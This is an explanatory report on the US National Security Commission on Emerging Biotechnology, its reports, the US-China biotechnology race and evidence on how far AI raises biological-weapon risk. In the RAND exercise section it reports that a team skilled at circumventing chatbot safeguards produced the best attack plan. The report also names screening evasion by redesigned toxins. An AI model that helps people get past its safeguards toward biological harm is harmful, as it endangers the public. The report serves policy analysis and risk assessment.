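# AI in the work of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

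## The commission, its mandate and its reports

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body in the legislative branch of the US government. Congress created it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2022, which President Biden signed on December 27, 2021. The NDAA is the annual law that sets US defense policy. The commission studies biotechnology as a matter of national security and recommends what Congress and federal agencies should do about it, but it has no power to regulate.

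The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, uses the loose term "emerging biotechnology" for methods that let people engineer biology, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, for use in medicine, farming and manufacturing. Much of the commission's published work on the subject discusses AI, because AI models can now predict and design biological molecules, and this ability might also help someone make a weapon.

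### The founding statute

The commission keeps a copy of its founding law, section 1091 of the act, on its website as U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023). Congress gave the new body a fairly narrow purpose: to examine emerging biotechnology as it bears on the present and future work of the Department of Defense (DoD), and to make recommendations. The scope of the review is much wider. It takes in whatever methods, means and investments the country needs to "advance and secure" biotechnology for its national security as a whole. Congress listed eleven topics:

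- US competitiveness in biotechnology and biomanufacturing
- ways to keep and protect a technological advantage
- international cooperation and competition, including foreign investment
- investment in basic and advanced research
- later-stage development and testing, and military adoption of the results
- workforce and education
- risks from advances in the military use of biotechnology
- ethical, legal, social and environmental questions
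- international standards for the tools of biotechnology, for related cybersecurity and for digital biosecurity
- data sharing among government, industry and universities, with protection for privacy and security
- ways to manage a technology that changes quickly

A final catch-all entry let the commission take up anything else it thought relevant to national security.

Most of the list concerns competitiveness, investment and people. Its one entry on risks covers military uses, but not terrorism, accidents or the misuse of commercial tools. Congress wrote the section in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it does not mention artificial intelligence. But the phrase "associated technologies", which recurs throughout the section, is broad enough to include AI, as is the catch-all entry.

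Congress also required federal departments to supply the information the commission asked for, and allowed DoD to provide it with staff, money and office services. The final report had to be unclassified but could include a classified annex.

### Members and chairs

The commission has twelve seats. The chair and senior minority member of each chamber's armed services committee filled eight, each choosing one sitting member of their own chamber and one outsider. The four party leaders in the House and Senate chose one person each, so the majority and minority sides each picked six in total. The outsiders had to be recognized experts from civilian life, with experience in biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy.

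The members of Congress on the commission are Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and Representatives Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. The Wikipedia article *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* gives the backgrounds of most of the others. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexander Titus was assistant director for biotechnology in DoD's research and engineering office. Angela Belcher is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dawn Meyerriecks was a deputy director of the CIA, Dov Zakheim was DoD's comptroller, and Paul Arcangeli was staff director of the House Armed Services Committee. Michelle Rozo is vice chair. Four of the seven commissioners from outside Congress came from defense or intelligence work, as one might expect given who appointed them.

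The armed services committees took most of a year to choose the leadership, and announced a chair and vice chair on December 30, 2022. The first chair was Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for other firms. Young replaced him in September 2024, and Kelly seems to have left the commission entirely. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (Frazer, Moss and Evans, 2025), a staff presentation to the National Academies two weeks after the final report came out, lists eleven commissioners, not including Kelly.

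The change put a sitting senator, who could introduce bills, in charge of the final report. An industry executive had been in charge of the interim report and the AI papers. On April 9, 2025, the day after the commission published its final report, its congressional members introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would put one of the main recommendations into law.

### From recommendation to law

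The executive branch could carry out some of the commission's recommendations by itself, but most need Congress. Where money is involved, Congress has to act twice, once to authorize the program, which means permitting or ordering it, and once to appropriate the money. The NDAA only authorizes, even when it names sums. According to the summary of the fiscal 2025 act in Legilist's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, the act authorizes appropriations but provides no budget authority, which comes from appropriations laws.

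The commission wants Congress to authorize the Department of Energy to create the Web of Biological Data, a proposed system that would give researchers one entry point to high-quality biological data. Authorization alone would allow the department to build the system but provide no new money for it. A recommendation that "became law" in an NDAA may therefore result in a funded program, or only in an unfunded plan, deadline or permission.

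The NDAA was always the most likely vehicle, because the armed services committees write it and their leaders chose two thirds of the commission. Congress also passes an NDAA every year, unlike most science policy bills.

### LLMs and biological design tools

The commission calls the use of artificial intelligence in biology and biotechnology "AIxBio". Its staff paper *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024), the first of four short papers on the subject, divides the field in two, using a comparison borrowed from Steph Batalis of Georgetown University.

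A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained mainly on text, usually from the internet, that answers in plain language. The commission's staff give the example of ChatGPT, which anyone can question by typing. In early 2024 the staff judged that such chatbots had uneven scientific ability but were useful for some tasks, such as working out why an experiment had failed.

A biological design tool (BDT) is an AI model trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, microscope images or the three-dimensional structures of molecules, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. The best-known example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, takes the sequence of building blocks in a protein and predicts the shape into which the protein folds. That shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will stick to it. Laboratories had worked out the structures of about 100,000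 unique proteins by experiment, while billions of sequences were known, so reliable predictions save a great deal of work. The white papers also mention BDTs that produce new molecules, such as ProGen, a Salesforce model that generates proteins not found in nature.

The important difference for policy is who can use the tools. The staff thought that people without training in both biology and computer science could not use BDTs, and much of their reasoning about danger rests on that. This division was already starting to weaken when they made it. Their third paper, collected in the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), noted that one company had announced a chatbot that could operate a whole set of BDTs for its user.

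### The documents and their standing

| Date | Document | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Interim report | Report to Congress and the President, required by the founding law |
| January 2024 | Four AIxBio white papers: *Introduction to AI and Biotech*, *Emerging Technologies*, *Risks of AIxBio*, *Policy Options for AIxBio* | Staff papers, not official positions |
| April 2024 | Paper on gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order | Not one of the reports that the law required |
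| April 8, 2025 | Final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* | Report to Congress and the President, with the commission's formal recommendations |

The interim report is dated December 2023, but according to NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024), the commission released it at the beginning of 2024, so it reached the public at about the same time as the white papers.

Each white paper ends with a disclaimer that commission staff wrote it "with input from the expert Commissioners" and that its content does not necessarily represent positions the commission officially adopted. The white papers contain the commission's most detailed public discussion of AI and biological weapons. When the third paper plays down the danger from LLMs, that is the staff's judgment in January 2024, and it would be wrong to quote it as a finding that the twelve members agreed on. The National Academies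 distributed the papers as background reading for a workshop on AI and automated laboratories in April 2024.

The final report carries the most weight. For NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) the commission held more than 1,800 consultations, visited sites around the country, met foreign officials and went through classified as well as public material. The result is 49 recommendations to Congress, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and a request for at least $15 billion over five years. The commission arranged them in six groups, which it calls pillars:

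1. make biotechnology a national priority
2. help private companies bring products to scale
3. use biotechnology for defense
4. out-innovate strategic competitors
5. build a workforce
6. work with allies

The commission numbered its recommendations by pillar, part and order, so 4.1a is the first recommendation in the first part of the fourth pillar. That pillar contains the proposals on biological data and on protection against misuse, so most of the material relevant to AI is there. The commission put eighteen of the 49 recommendations in its executive summary as top priorities, each worded as something Congress "must" do. The wording of lower-ranked proposals is often "should".

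The commission reissued the report in September 2025 and July 2026, and both versions still carry the date April 2025. No recommendation appears to have changed. All eighteen headline recommendations read the same in the September and July files, and the complete texts differ in length by only 45 characters. The difference could be a corrected figure or reference. It seems unlikely to be a new policy, though a word may have changed in the detailed chapters. The pillars and the sum of money also match what the Congressional Research Service described nine days after the original came out. In both files, an endnote numbered 313 sits between numbers 8 and 9, which suggests that somebody added a source after the numbering was fixed.

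### How long the commission lasts

Published dates for the commission's beginning and end differ. Under the founding law, it began 30 days after enactment, in late January 2022. The Wikipedia article gives March 2022, when the armed services committees announced their appointments, and the April 2025 staff presentation gives March 2023.

The law, as first passed, ends the commission eighteen months after its final report rather than on a fixed date. The commission's interim report gave an end date of June 2026, so the commission was presumably planning to finish the final report by December 2024. It published the report in April 2025 instead, which moved the end date to October 8, 2026, without any vote to extend.

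Yet the commission was still working after that day. On October 15, 2026, it released a paper on biological alternatives to chemical fertilizer, as Bergeson (2026) reported in *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply*.

A bill from one of the commissioners may explain this. On October 1, 2024, Khanna introduced the short *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (Bill Sponsor, 2024). Congress had originally allowed two years for the final report, and the bill's wording implies that Congress had since extended this to three. Khanna proposed three and a half years, and a fixed end to the commission on December 31, 2026. The bill did not pass under its own name, but later events fit its terms better than the older ones. A three-year limit would have expired in January 2025, more than two months before the report appeared, and the fertilizer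 paper came out a week after the eighteen months ended. Congress may have put Khanna's dates into a larger act, or the commission may have formally submitted its report after April 8, which would have started the eighteen months later.

The commission has planned to work through all of 2026. NSCEB called 2026 "our final year" in its account of its work in 2025, and says on its website that its remaining task is to explain and expand on its recommendations. Young was still chair in late September, when Maddox (2026) interviewed him for *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*. In early December 2026, the commission most likely still exists and has a few weeks left.

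## The commission's case that the main danger is falling behind

The commission's main worry about AI in biology is that the United States will use too little of it, too late. It also takes misuse seriously, but as a risk to manage while the country adopts the technology.

### Three aims and three risks

The interim report of December 2023, which the National Academies reprinted with the white papers, has only a short passage on AI. The commission put it in the chapter on speeding up innovation, although the report has a separate chapter on misuse. Other parts of the government had already looked closely at the promises and risks of AI, it wrote, so it would look for policies that help experts adopt the technology responsibly. It had three aims:

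- **Wider adoption.** AI can help at many stages of biological work, but people have to collaborate and build shared platforms before the various tools are easy to reach.
- **Better data.** Models need enough biological data, of good enough quality and variety, to give helpful results.
- **Safeguards.** Someone could misuse advanced computing, and the commission wanted to understand what protections the country could or should adopt.

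The first two were plans in outline. The third was still a question.

A month later, NSCEB staff listed three "key risks" in the first white paper. The first was failing to use AI. AI tools had already sped up discovery, so a country that neglected them would delay its own breakthroughs and might fall behind competitors. The second was inaccurate output. A model with a faulty algorithm, or one trained on biased or incomplete data, could lead a laboratory to run experiments that waste time and money. The third was that AI might help someone make and spread a harmful biological agent.

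The first two risks are mostly about losing time and only the third is about deliberate harm, though the staff did not call this order a ranking. They qualified the third risk by noting that there was very little quantitative study of how much AI would help an attacker. The same caveat applies to the first, since the paper has no estimate of how many discoveries or years would be lost through slow adoption.

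There is a good argument for treating delay as the main danger. Most of what AI might do in biology is useful, and people will die of diseases that faster research would have made treatable. The commission also regards biotechnology as the best defense against biological weapons, so in its view, slowing adoption for the sake of safety would leave the United States less safe. And the leading country has the most say over how everyone uses the technology. The commission expects that China would use that position badly, and cites its genomic surveillance of the Uyghurs.

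### What AI could already do

The second white paper gives eleven short examples of AI at work in biology. Four of them give a fair idea of how well supported AI's promise in the field was.

Protein structure prediction was the most solid example. The staff named two publicly available programs, AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold, whose predictions could help researchers develop treatments. In April 2025, NSCEB reported that scientists had predicted hundreds of millions of structures with such tools, and that AlphaFold was accurate to within the width of an atom for most proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. As of 2026, the method is well established, though knowing a protein's shape is only the start of developing a drug.

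In drug screening, software sorts through millions of chemical compounds so that chemists can test only the promising ones. A public-private partnership called the ATOM Alliance had used one such platform to improve an existing cancer drug, and the first AI-designed drugs had recently entered clinical trials. In its final report, the commission singled out Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly lung disease, as the first fully AI-generated drug. It cites, among other sources, the company's own announcement that the drug had entered phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is evidence that AI can propose a plausible drug quickly, but not that the drug works. Insilico's research facilities are in Hong Kong, so the commission's best example of an AI-designed drug is partly a Chinese achievement.

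Automated laboratories were already operating. At Emerald Cloud Lab, robots guided by AI made and checked proteins and DNA, sparing scientists a lot of repetitive work. The commission wanted many more of these laboratories, and in 2025 it asked Congress to let the National Science Foundation set up a network of them. Its staff were still pressing the idea late that year in a discussion paper on the future of science, which had "enabling autonomous scientific discovery" as one of its three topics. NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025* summarizes the paper.

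For antibody design, the staff cited GUIDE, a program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for quickly developing and validating antibodies against public health threats. This was the weakest of the four examples, because the staff described GUIDE's purpose but did not mention any antibody it had produced.

The commission expects computer models and automated experiments to inform each other. A diagram in its final report shows this cutting the time needed to develop a new product from "years to decades" to "days to months", and the cost from billions of dollars to thousands. It is hard to see how this could hold for medicines, since they still have to be tested in people, and the effects take time to appear.

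### The "ChatGPT moment"

The commission's staff wrote in January 2024 that most large biotechnology companies already used AI in some part of their work, but that biology had not yet had its "ChatGPT moment". They meant the arrival of a model, or set of models, that would transform the whole field at once by making it faster and easier for experts to develop drugs, foods and industrial chemicals. They thought this was likely to happen soon, and that companies in the United States, China and elsewhere were trying to achieve it.

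By April 2025 the commission had dropped the word "likely". It wrote that there will be such a moment, and that if China gets there first, the United States "will never catch up", no matter how fast it moves.

This is a much bigger claim than that AI will be important in biology, and the commission does not defend it in any one place. It seems to reason that breakthroughs that used to take decades will soon take years, so a short head start will be worth more than before. On this view, the leader can turn discoveries into patents and factories, undercut everyone else and then cut off supplies, which the commission calls "steal, scale and strangle". The leader can also gather the biological data that the next models depend on, and set the norms.

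Only the first of these reasons is about the breakthrough itself. The others are about what a country does afterward with its factories, data and diplomats, which a country that came second could also do.

History, including the history in the commission's own report, does not offer much support either. Americans were the first to fly, but by the First World War the United States had fallen behind in military aviation, and it recovered in time to dominate the air in the Second. It invented computer chips, all but lost the ability to make the most advanced ones, and then, by the commission's account, became a global hub for making them again after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022. The commission also argues that acting now would avoid spending on the scale of the CHIPS Act to catch up later, which implies that catching up would be expensive but possible.

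China's progress is even harder to reconcile with the claim that an early lead is permanent. The United States led biotechnology from the 1970s, with the first company, the first synthetic insulin and the leading role in the Human Genome Project. China has since closed the gap, which gave the commission reason to write its report.

ChatGPT did not give OpenAI a lasting monopoly, because competitors, some of them Chinese, released comparable chatbots. AlphaFold is biology's closest equivalent to a ChatGPT moment, and the staff listed it alongside a rival program, with both open to the public. A lead might last longer if a company kept the next breakthrough secret, but the commission would need to show why the secret would last this time.

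A more modest version of the argument still holds. If AI makes it cheap to design molecules, testing and making them will be the slow and costly steps. A country that already does those steps quickly will gain the most from good models, whoever built them. Groenewegen Lau (2025), of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany, told a US congressional advisory commission that China's most striking advantages in biotechnology include public research funding, fast patient recruitment for clinical trials, and clusters that bring together talent, start-ups and contract researchers. China would keep these advantages even if an American laboratory released the best model first.

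### From "leader" to "falling behind"

In December 2023 the commission's chair and vice chair wrote that the United States was "still the global biotechnology leader". Sixteen months later the commission, under a new chair, referred back to that assessment and revised it, writing that the country was now "falling behind in key areas" and had three years to act. The commission did not explain in the executive summary how it arrived at that figure.

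The final report is inconsistent about whether the United States has already fallen behind. The opening letter says the country is already behind in some areas. The executive summary warns that it will "risk falling behind" without swift action, and on the next page describes the consequences of "falling further behind". Chapter 1 starts from the premise that, for now, the United States "enjoys the global lead". Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage* used the phrase "dangerously close to falling behind China".

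It is also unclear what happened between the two reports. The final report follows many of its trends only to 2023 or earlier, including China's shares of clinical trials and highly cited papers, the number of licensing deals, and the stock market value of Chinese firms. The commission may have spent 2024 learning about a change that had mostly happened before it published the interim report.

The commission's language has since hardened. In February 2026, the chair and vice chair wrote in NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026) that the United States "is losing" and that China was moving faster than they had expected. Senator Young was more careful in June, when the Indian news agency IANS (2026) quoted him as saying "we are starting to fall behind on innovation and scale-up". A staff paper from December 2025 made the narrowest claim, and probably the most defensible. According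 to OODA Loop's *Urgent action needed to maintain US global leadership over China*, it found China beginning to outpace the United States in "certain domains" of biopharmaceutical innovation.

### Three pieces of evidence

The executive summary leans on three striking facts about China, and all three are weaker than they look.

The only one about AI concerns BioMap, a company founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology firm Baidu. BioMap announced the first AI model for the life sciences with more than 100 billion parameters, and calls it the largest of its kind. The commission's source for the claim is BioMap's own website. Parameters are the internal numbers that a model adjusts during training. A model with more of them can capture more complicated patterns if it has enough data and computing power, but the number of parameters reflects the effort put into a model more than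 its ability. More useful measures would be how often the model's predictions hold up in a laboratory, or how many of the molecules it designs work as intended. The quality of the training data also matters. In its case study of AlphaFold, the commission gives much of the credit to the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that scientists built over decades under strict quality rules. A huge model trained on poor data could easily be worse than a small one trained on data of that quality.

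The second fact is a 400-fold increase in Chinese spending on biopharmaceutical research and development over ten years, which the commission took from an article on the industry website Labiotech. Chinese investment has clearly grown a great deal, but probably not by a factor of 400, which would require growth of about 82 percent a year. Groenewegen Lau puts all Chinese research spending in 2024, in every field, at 3.6 trillion yuan. If biopharma received a tenth of that, a 400-fold rise would mean that the whole country had spent only about 900 million yuan on it ten years before, well under $200 million, and even less if biopharma's share was smaller. This seems too little for an industry that the Chinese government had named a strategic priority in 2011. The number may cover only one kind of spending or one group of companies.

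The third is a 2024 survey by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the American industry's trade group, in which 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on the Chinese manufacturer WuXi AppTec or other China-based firms. In the executive summary, the commission qualifies this figure with "for at least some component of their manufacturing", so a company with a single contract could count. Twenty pages later, the commission drops the qualification and calls the industry "utterly reliant" on WuXi AppTec.

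The survey is still decent evidence that replacing Chinese contractors would disrupt many American companies. But other figures suggest the dependence is smaller. ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit*, a critical but friendly review of the report, reports that China supplied less than 6 percent of US imports of finished medicines in 2024, and 8 percent of the active ingredients in prescription drugs. China had about a tenth of the world's capacity for making biological medicines, behind the United States and the European Union. In ChinaTalk's view, much of what people call a biotechnology supply risk is about bulk chemicals for cheap generic drugs.

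### Where the two countries stood in 2025 and 2026

The commission had better evidence than this, and more has appeared since. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favors a tougher policy on China, counted clinical trials of the most innovative drugs. Gimenez gave totals for clinical trials of every kind in testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
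|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited papers in synthetic biology, 2010 | 45% | 13% | NSCEB |
| Most-cited papers in synthetic biology, 2023 | 7% | 60% | NSCEB |
| Trials of the most innovative drugs, 2016 | 45% | about 5% | ITIF |
| Trials of the most innovative drugs, 2025 | 33% | 30% | ITIF |
| All clinical trials, 2025 | about 6,200 | about 7,700 | Gimenez |

On these measures China has quickly caught up or gone ahead. Foreign companies are also buying rights to Chinese drugs. The value of these licensing deals rose from about $13.9 billion in 2021 to $137.7 billion in 2025, according to Gimenez. This supports the commission's view that China now innovates as well as copies. It fits less well with the story that opens the final report, in which Shanghai researchers cure cancer and Beijing withholds the drug during a crisis over Taiwan. A drug is harder to withhold once its maker has sold the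 foreign rights, although the foreign partner might still depend on a Chinese factory.

The United States does better in broader comparisons. A June 2025 index from Harvard's Belfer Center, reported by NBC DFW, put it ahead in all five technologies covered, including AI and biotechnology. China had "the most immediate opportunity to overtake" in biotechnology, because the gap there was narrow.

None of this measures AI-enabled biology directly. Trials in 2025 mostly reflect drug projects that began years earlier, and an index that scores AI and biotechnology separately doesn't measure how well a country combines them. The commission's update, *U.S. vs. China* (2026), compares what the two governments are doing. China's 2026 Five-Year Plan orders a national system of data resources and a framework for AI training data, while members of Congress had only introduced bills on AI-ready biological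 data that March. The commission concludes that China is "running the NSCEB's playbook", but it compares Chinese plans with American results. On manufacturing, for example, it credits China with announcing partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants, without saying how many of those plants are operating, and then faults the American program because none of its three announced facilities is operating yet.

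The case that China has caught up in drug development is strong, but the case that it is about to win in AI for biology rests mainly on plans, a large supply of data and one company's claims about its model.

### Critics of the race, and the commission's answer

ChinaTalk's main complaint is that the commission treats China as a single actor that achieves whatever it sets out to do. Chinese ministries, provinces and cities run their own funds, often with little coordination, and tend to favor big projects over risky ideas. ChinaTalk also considers "biotech" too broad a word. A cancer drug, a modified crop and a bioplastic have different investors, regulators and obstacles, so it is unclear what leading in all of them would mean. ChinaTalk nonetheless calls the commission's request for $15 billion a necessary first step.

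The commission and ChinaTalk also give very different figures for how much Chinese talent trained abroad returns home. The commission reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese PhDs who study abroad go home. ChinaTalk reports that over 90 percent of Chinese AI specialists educated in the United States were still there as of 2019. Both could be true because they describe different groups, but ChinaTalk's group is closer to the people who would build biological AI models.

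BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) describes the report as treating biotechnology as a zero-sum game, in which slowing China down is as good as speeding up the United States. It also notes that the commission finished its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding, made deep cuts to the National Institutes of Health and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff. If falling behind is the main danger, these cuts may matter more than anything BioMap has done. The commission had written that America's problem was "tripping over our own shoelaces", by which it mostly meant slow regulation and a lack of money for scaling up.

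Others doubt that slowing China down would help. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022), which predates all the commission's reports, argues that progress in biotechnology depends more on international collaboration than progress in other high-tech industries does, and especially on ties between the United States and China. For *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms*, Wu (2026) interviewed investors and executives at the industry's annual convention who worried that blanket bans on Chinese deals would hurt American entrepreneurs.

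The commission anticipated some of this. It wrote that the United States should rely on its private capital, its universities and its openness to foreign talent rather than try to "out-China China". It wanted export controls to be "surgical and nimble", and wanted the government to change them if they set American companies back. It was less flexible about investment and supply chains, where it thought broad restrictions would do little damage at home, though the executives at the convention evidently disagree.

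The commission also denied that speed and safety conflict. It wrote that innovation "need not come at the cost of safety, security, and responsibility" and that giving up American values for a short-term gain would eventually weaken the country's leadership. This is easier to believe of a country with a comfortable lead than of one with three years to avoid permanent defeat. Someone who fully accepted the commission's warning would find it hard to justify even a few months' delay to test a promising model.

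The commission's best reply to the charge of zero-sum thinking is the last of its four principles for action, which calls for working with other countries, "including China where prudent", on best practices and standards for biosafety and biosecurity. Such standards might prevent or limit a biological threat wherever it came from, and a lead in biotechnology would not protect a country from an accident in Wuhan or Boston. In the interim report the commission had gone further and compared biotechnology with cyberspace. It argued that each government needs to understand the other's civilian work, because a misreading could lead to escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, made a similar point on the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* warns that perceptions, more than real capabilities,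 may drive the risk from AI and biological weapons, and urges the two leaders to start work on the problem.

The principle has had little effect on the commission's own program. Several of its 49 recommendations would keep American data, money or equipment out of Chinese hands, but none calls for talks with China. The closest is a proposal that the State Department help develop international norms and standards, for which the commission requested $50 million of a total $15.1 billion.

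## How much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons

In January 2024 the commission's staff thought that AI added little to the danger of biological weapons. The third white paper, NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), argued that LLMs mostly repeated published information and could not teach laboratory skill, and that biological design tools (BDTs) were too difficult for amateurs. The staff worried mainly about experts using BDTs. They were wise to limit their judgment of LLMs to "at this time", because parts of the assessment went out of date within about two years.

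### The risk table

The staff asked policymakers to consider three factors: the type of tool, the user's skill at biological experiments, and whether the user means well. The staff put the first two in a table adapted from an explainer by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University.

| User | LLM | BDT |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Can gather and summarize existing knowledge about pathogens. **Risk:** novices may believe they know enough to make a weapon when they don't | Probably out of reach without deep knowledge of biology and computer science. **Risk:** none of concern |
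| Expert | Can gather information, help work out why an experiment failed, and suggest ideas, including for new pathogens or toxins. **Risk:** none of concern | Can shorten research by picking out the most promising experiments. **Risks:** more harmful pathogens, pathogens that evade screening or detection, and a small chance of a harmful design by accident |

In the table cell for experts using LLMs, the staff listed help with ideas for new pathogens as an "advantage" but wrote that there was no risk of concern. They may have meant that an expert could come up with such ideas anyway. CSET similarly says that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI. The important question for policy is then how much better someone does with AI than with the internet alone, which researchers call "uplift".

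The table does not include intent. The staff admitted that intent is hard to determine, and discussed it mostly in relation to accidents. A model trained on incomplete data could mislead a well-meaning scientist into making something more dangerous than intended, so they wanted safeguards to account for wrong answers as well as people who mean harm.

They played down LLMs for two reasons. A chatbot might quickly find a mutation that makes a virus spread faster, but only because scientists had already published it. Putting such a mutation into a virus also takes extensive hands-on training, which an LLM can't provide.

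The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Much published information is hard to find, understand, or apply to a particular problem, and a chatbot that tutors the user can help with all three without revealing anything new. The argument depends mostly on the second reason, because it would still apply to a chatbot that could answer every question correctly.

The staff repeated their caveat that few studies had measured the risk from either kind of tool. Researchers had used BDTs to generate potentially risky genetic sequences on a computer, but nobody had shown that the sequences would produce a harmful agent. The evidence for the danger the staff took most seriously was therefore no better than the evidence on the dangers they dismissed. It had not improved much by June 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists held an expert roundtable. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*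 (Mount, 2026) reports that the participants were still identifying bottlenecks in understanding and recognizing the threats.

### The RAND exercise

The staff supported their judgment on LLMs by citing an article in *Foreign Policy* and one experiment, by the research organization RAND. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the experiment, in which teams of researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack.

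Twelve main teams of three people worked on four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed LLMs from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and scored it again.

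The main measure was "viability", the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This lowers the scores of lopsided plans. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

| Access | Teams | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
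| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Either LLM | 8 | 3.30 |

The teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

This is a null result from twelve teams, and it does not rule out a fairly large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to about 0.8 points better. The makeup of the team seems to have mattered more. Mouton and colleagues added three teams in one of the scenarios, all with access to an LLM. Two had experience of operations but little of biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. But only four experts scored its plan, and the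 plan did not go through the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by its chat logs, the team also seems to have succeeded through careful reading of scientific papers, with little help from the model.

The exercise tested the models' safeguards along with their knowledge. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B gave more information, but its users had to spend time checking it. A model with the same knowledge and no safeguards might have helped more.

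The RAND exercise also tested only planning. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND may therefore have overstated its results in concluding that LLMs do not increase the risk of an attack. The commission's staff went further beyond the evidence by citing RAND for a claim about the *creation* of a weapon. The exercise involved no laboratory work, so it could not support the staff's more important argument, which was about laboratory skill.

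Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself. They wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and they advised watching later models. They also noted that biological attacks are rare. A database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years contains 36 that used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Those 36 are about 0.02 percent of the total, although RAND printed the figure as 0.0001 percent.

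### Experts with design tools

The best review of what BDTs could do came out in March 2025. For the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee of scientists looked at tools trained on biological data and left general chatbots out, so its findings bear on the right-hand column of the staff's table. The committee considered three tasks, from the easiest to the hardest:

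- **Designing toxins and other single molecules.** Existing tools could do this, and could redesign a known toxin so that it might get past the screening of DNA orders. The harm would probably be local, because a toxin does not spread from person to person.
- **Making an existing pathogen more dangerous.** Tools could model some specific features related to this, but poor data and the complexity of the biology limited them.
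- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no data set that could train one.

The staff had listed evasion of screening and more harmful pathogens together. The committee agreed with the staff about evasion but was much more doubtful about the pathogens.

Its main reason was a lack of data. Nobody had built an equivalent of the Protein Data Bank for the behavior of viruses. For the virus that causes COVID-19, researchers had deposited more than 15 million genome sequences, but had measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. A model trained on sequences alone doesn't learn which ones are dangerous. The severity and spread of a disease also depend on many genes at once and on the host. Someone also still has to make and test whatever a tool designs. The National Academies committee wrote that better design models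 do nothing to remove this bottleneck, though better automated laboratories might.

Because this could change, the committee proposed an "if-then" strategy, in which DoD and the US AI Safety Institute would watch for particular data sets and abilities and reassess the risk when one appeared. One example was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate.

Something close to that appeared six months later, in September 2025, when researchers reported that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes how a team from the Arc Institute in California built the most promising designs, some of which produced new viruses. The model was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from across the tree of life.

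In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, disputes that these viruses were really novel. The team had given the model extra training on a collection that included many near-copies of the virus it was imitating. Eukaryote compares this to training a chatbot on 134 copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line, and then praising the poetry it produces.

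If eukaryote is right, the result is closer to the committee's second task than to its third. It is still a working virus with an AI-written genome, which seems enough to justify the reassessment the committee had in mind. It does not show that anyone could do the same for a virus that infects people, for which the data are worse and testing is far more dangerous. The staff's concern about experts using BDTs therefore looks reasonable, but the evidence so far is for toxins and evasion of screening rather than for pandemics.

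### Novices with chatbots, at a computer

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Experts usually pass on in person the know-how needed to work out why an experiment has failed, so the result undermined the argument that LLMs only repeat published information.

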